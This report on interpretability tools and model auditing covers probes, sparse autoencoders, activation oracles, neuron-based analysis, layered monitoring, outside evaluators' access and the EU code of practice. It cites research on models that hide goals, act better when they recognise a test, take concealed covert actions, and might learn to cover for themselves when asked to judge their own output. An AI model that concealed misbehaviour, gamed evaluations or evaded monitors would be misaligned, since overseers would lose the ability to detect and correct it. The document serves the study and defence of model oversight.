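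This matters most when the auditor has no hypothesis, which *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) calls the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. The paper suggests ranking an oracle's answers by the probability the oracle gave them and checking the most likely ones by hand. This ranking had an AUROC above 0.66 for every oracle tested, which is better than chance but still leaves the auditor a lot to check.

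### Using both

White-box tools have been most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and black-box tests for confirming them. For the model that opposed AI regulation, SAE features pointed the agent to a topic, and ordinary questions on that topic exposed the bias. Marks and colleagues' second team alternated between the two kinds of method. It noticed odd replies, traced them to SAE features, and then wrote a new prompt listing the behaviours it had found, which activated the feature for reward-model errors. *How to train your model organism* recommends testing white-box tools together with black-box access, since an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly send prompts too.

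Developers can also layer monitors. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied cases in which a misleading hint influenced a model's answer. Reading only the final answer missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. The paper recommends reading the answers first, then the reasoning, and using activations to check the remaining cases. A probe for those cases would need labelled examples, which a developer could collect by asking the model the same question with and without the hint.

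Combining methods adds little when they make the same mistakes. Tillman and Mossing combined a prompted probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer, and the combination did no better than the stronger of the two. Both signals came from the same model considering the same question. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues combined probes and language models that made different mistakes, and the combination beat either one. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model asked to judge its own output might learn to cover for itself, and that the monitoring question could be its cue. This is another reason to use a second monitor with different weights, or a plain probe, which adds no such question.

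## Obstacles to routine use

An auditor needs access to a model's activations to combine white-box and black-box methods. Most users and outside evaluators don't have it, because the developer's interface returns only text. Developers have full access, but they face other obstacles, including the cost of the tools and disagreement about what the tools should detect.

### Access for outside evaluators

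*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares evaluating a model through text alone to studying biology without a microscope. Evaluators have found risks this way, but they struggle to assess some more complex tendencies, such as deception. A deceptive model may behave well only when it recognises a test, and a more capable model will probably be better at hiding this awareness.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its argument for more access on this problem. Its most direct evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that the model conceals) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

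That experiment did not manipulate the activations, so it supports giving evaluators access to a model's reasoning more directly than it supports giving them access to its activations. The argument for access to activations depends on Anthropic's steering experiments and on evaluation awareness that models don't put into words. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. This goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production. Apollo Research also tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from the access it asks for.

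Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the model's unedited reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with weaker safeguards, which can reveal tendencies that safety training hides. If a developer steers the model during its own tests to suppress awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should get an interface that does the same. They should also get any other access the developer's own evaluators had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This rule would cover new methods without anyone having to list them in advance.

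Deeper access to a model creates security risks. Someone who can read its activations can often recover much of the prompt that produced them, which may be confidential, and someone who can steer the model can remove its refusals. Developers are also tightening their security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

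Apollo Research answers that evaluators could work in isolated, protected environments, but leaves the technical details to future research. Some kinds of access need not reveal much. For example, an evaluator could switch a developer's steering vector on and off without seeing the vector or the model's weights.

Another option is to place evaluators inside the company, so that activations never leave it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a law that would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. However, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found that being on site doesn't guarantee access to the model.

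### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may choose another. Under the timetable in the *Overview*, the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models.

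According to Apollo Research, the code's definition of adequate access for a company's own evaluators covers the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations, logits (scores for every possible next token) and gradients (which show how small internal changes would affect the output). Apollo Research also cites requirements that evaluations be rigorous and that evaluators minimise the risk of a model deceiving them.

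Providers who sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must also have independent external evaluators test their models. Kris Yotam's wiki article on the code lists two exemptions, one for a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which are the kind of evidence that white-box methods should supplement.

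The code is ambiguous about how much access outside evaluators need. "Appropriate" access could mean prompts and minimal documentation, partial access to internals, or full white-box access with comprehensive documentation. During drafting, industry lobbyists asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional and to stop emphasising white-box and grey-box access. Apollo Research wants the EU to issue guidelines defining state-of-the-art access.

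### Running and training the tools

A developer that has access still has to fit the tools into its serving software, which runs the model on batches of requests from many users. This software often splits the model across several processors, and it discards each layer's activations soon after the next layer has used them. To read activations, the developer has to copy them out or process them while the model runs. Steering is even harder when requests in the same batch need different vectors.

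The calculations for steering and probes are cheap, but storing activations is much more expensive. In a model with 60 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at two bytes per number, the residual stream takes up:

60 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 490,000 bytes per token

A token of English text takes about four bytes, so the full record of activations is more than 100,000 times the size of the transcript. The activations from a million 1,000-token conversations would fill about 490 terabytes, or about 8 terabytes for a single layer. Production probes avoid storing activations by computing a score immediately and keeping only the score. An investigator who later wants the activations has to run the saved transcript through the same version of the model again.

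SAEs need more computation than linear probes because they compare each activation with every item in the dictionary. With 32,768 items, this takes about 268 million operations per token at one layer, while a probe takes about 8,000. The SAE also has about 268 million weights, so a set covering all 60 layers would have about 16 billion weights and nearly two million dictionary items, each of which needs a label.

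The reinforcement learning stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took 576 processor-hours, which a large developer can easily supply. The computing needed rises with the size of the model, and each major new version requires training again. Using an NLA is the larger problem, because describing every token of a 1,000-token reply requires generating up to 500,000 tokens.

### Proving that a reading is right

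Cheaper tools would still leave developers without a way to look up what a model was really computing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose that claims about a model's internals meet the standards of other scientific claims:

- **Falsifiable.** A test could prove the claim wrong. A developer who says that a feature causes a fault should state in advance what will happen when someone changes the feature.
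- **Reproducible.** Repeated analysis finds the same mechanism, and the explanation still holds on unfamiliar data.
- **Predictive.** The claim identifies inputs on which the model will fail before anyone has seen it fail.

Lee and colleagues illustrate reproducibility with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for "doctor", and the model uses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that one neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, or it could represent "male". No example from the training data can distinguish these two explanations. A researcher would need sentences about female doctors and male nurses, and a claim of bias without them could be wrong.

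Many current findings don't meet these standards. Lee and colleagues note that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several features can appear to control the same behaviour. In a 2024 case, a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations did not carry over when they used ordinary web text. Prediction may be the hardest standard to meet, since access to an oracle, an NLA or an SAE did not help a predictor judge how a model would respond to an edited prompt.

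The danger is false confidence, which Barez and colleagues place among the main risks of interpretability, along with tools that fail in deployment, attackers who exploit them, and money diverted from better safety work. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Its detector never raises a false alarm, and the developer believes it catches 80% of hidden goals. If the detector finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to:

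(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the detector actually catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8.2%. The developer's estimate would be almost four times too low, and the clean result would look the same in both cases.

Developers can use model organisms to estimate the detection rate, but a detector may do better on planted flaws than on flaws that arise by accident. Researchers also need controls that show what a tool would report if there were nothing to find. SAEs can score similarly on common measures whether their activations come from a trained model or from one with random weights, so a good score alone does not show that the SAE found something the model had learned.

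### Neurons or learned features

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model to interpret. Early researchers studied individual neurons but found many that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, such neurons are arbitrary mixtures, and SAEs are an attempt to unmix them.

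In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most of these mixtures have an underlying theme. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, and also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. Other mixtures form as a neuron's job is extended during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have one job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how heavily weak activations are weighted and on what counts as one job.

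In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. thezvi notes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL itself.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on a newer Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so a small share of strong activations accounts for most of the neurons' effect on its predictions. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied. With these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text 95% of the time, although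 random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model forget a fact still usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

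Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have mixed meanings. Nanda also worries about completeness. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when active together with a neuron for socks, and nobody could tell this from the two labels. Tigges and colleagues partly address this by tracing how each neuron interacts with others, but a frontier model has millions of neurons and far more combinations of them.

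Neurons are attractive to developers because they come with the model and need no separate training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests them on safety tasks in open models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons are therefore a useful starting point for developers who have no labels, but a weaker choice than trained classifiers for filtering live traffic.

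The dispute may end with researchers using different tools for different parts of a model. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* to expect groups of directions for the residual stream, neurons for MLP layers, and a method that splits up the weights for attention.

### Practical goals or full understanding

If neurons are readable, the original goal of interpretability, a complete account of how a model works, looks more realistic. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from that goal by the end of 2025. Nanda describes spending the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, without learning much about whether they were useful. When the team then tried SAEs on concrete tasks, they were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers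 already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team set out to choose problems that matter directly for safety and to measure progress on them by experiment. The team starts with a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from recognising tests, and looks for a related task that it can measure on today's models. It still allows open-ended exploration, but aims to check after about two weeks whether this has led to such a task.

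The main argument for fully understanding a model is that a practical test covers only problems somebody has thought of, so passing it does not show that the model has no other way to deceive. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone could credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Amodei has written that researchers might be able to understand the inner workings of AI before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Cammarata adds that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining one part, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. "Deception" may also consist of several smaller mechanisms that a search for one deception feature would fail to distinguish.

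Nanda regards complete reverse-engineering as only one narrow route to safety. The evidence so far favours the practical approach for routine use, since the probes that screen Gemini and Claude traffic and the steering that exposed Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness worked without a full understanding of the models. These results do not show whether interpretability can provide guarantees.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted towards practical work. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). Alongside basic research, the team is concentrating on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that investigations of recent incidents often depend on knowing what a model was computing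 when it acted.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, evaluators who can read only text will miss more, which strengthens Apollo Research's case for access to activations.

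### Who runs the tools and who acts on the results

Few people outside the field have the skills to run these tools. Orgad and colleagues note that users need a detailed understanding of model internals and specialised software, so they tend to choose simpler alternatives when these exist. Academic incentives add to the problem, because researchers can publish a new method without showing that anybody can use it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described them as insufficiently actionable.

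AI agents may take over some of the specialist work. Agents wrote the neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons. But the AuditBench agent often ignored its tools or misread their output, so a developer can't yet assume that an agent will replace an experienced researcher. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields ask why a model behaved as it did, get an explanation in their own terms and request a correction. The paper is a research agenda with eight open questions, and no such system exists yet.

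People also need different things from the same finding. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs, while a policymaker wants a summary of whether the system complies with the rules. Learning that two layers interact helps neither of them. Orgad and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the intended user and the decision the finding should inform, and then to test whether acting on the finding works better than prompting or fine-tuning.

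Someone within a company also needs the authority to act on a warning. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This gives it more people to run and interpret the tools, but the company that wants to release a model still decides whether to delay it. Under the law Amodei proposes, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a release, or even a training run, if it judged the risk unacceptable.
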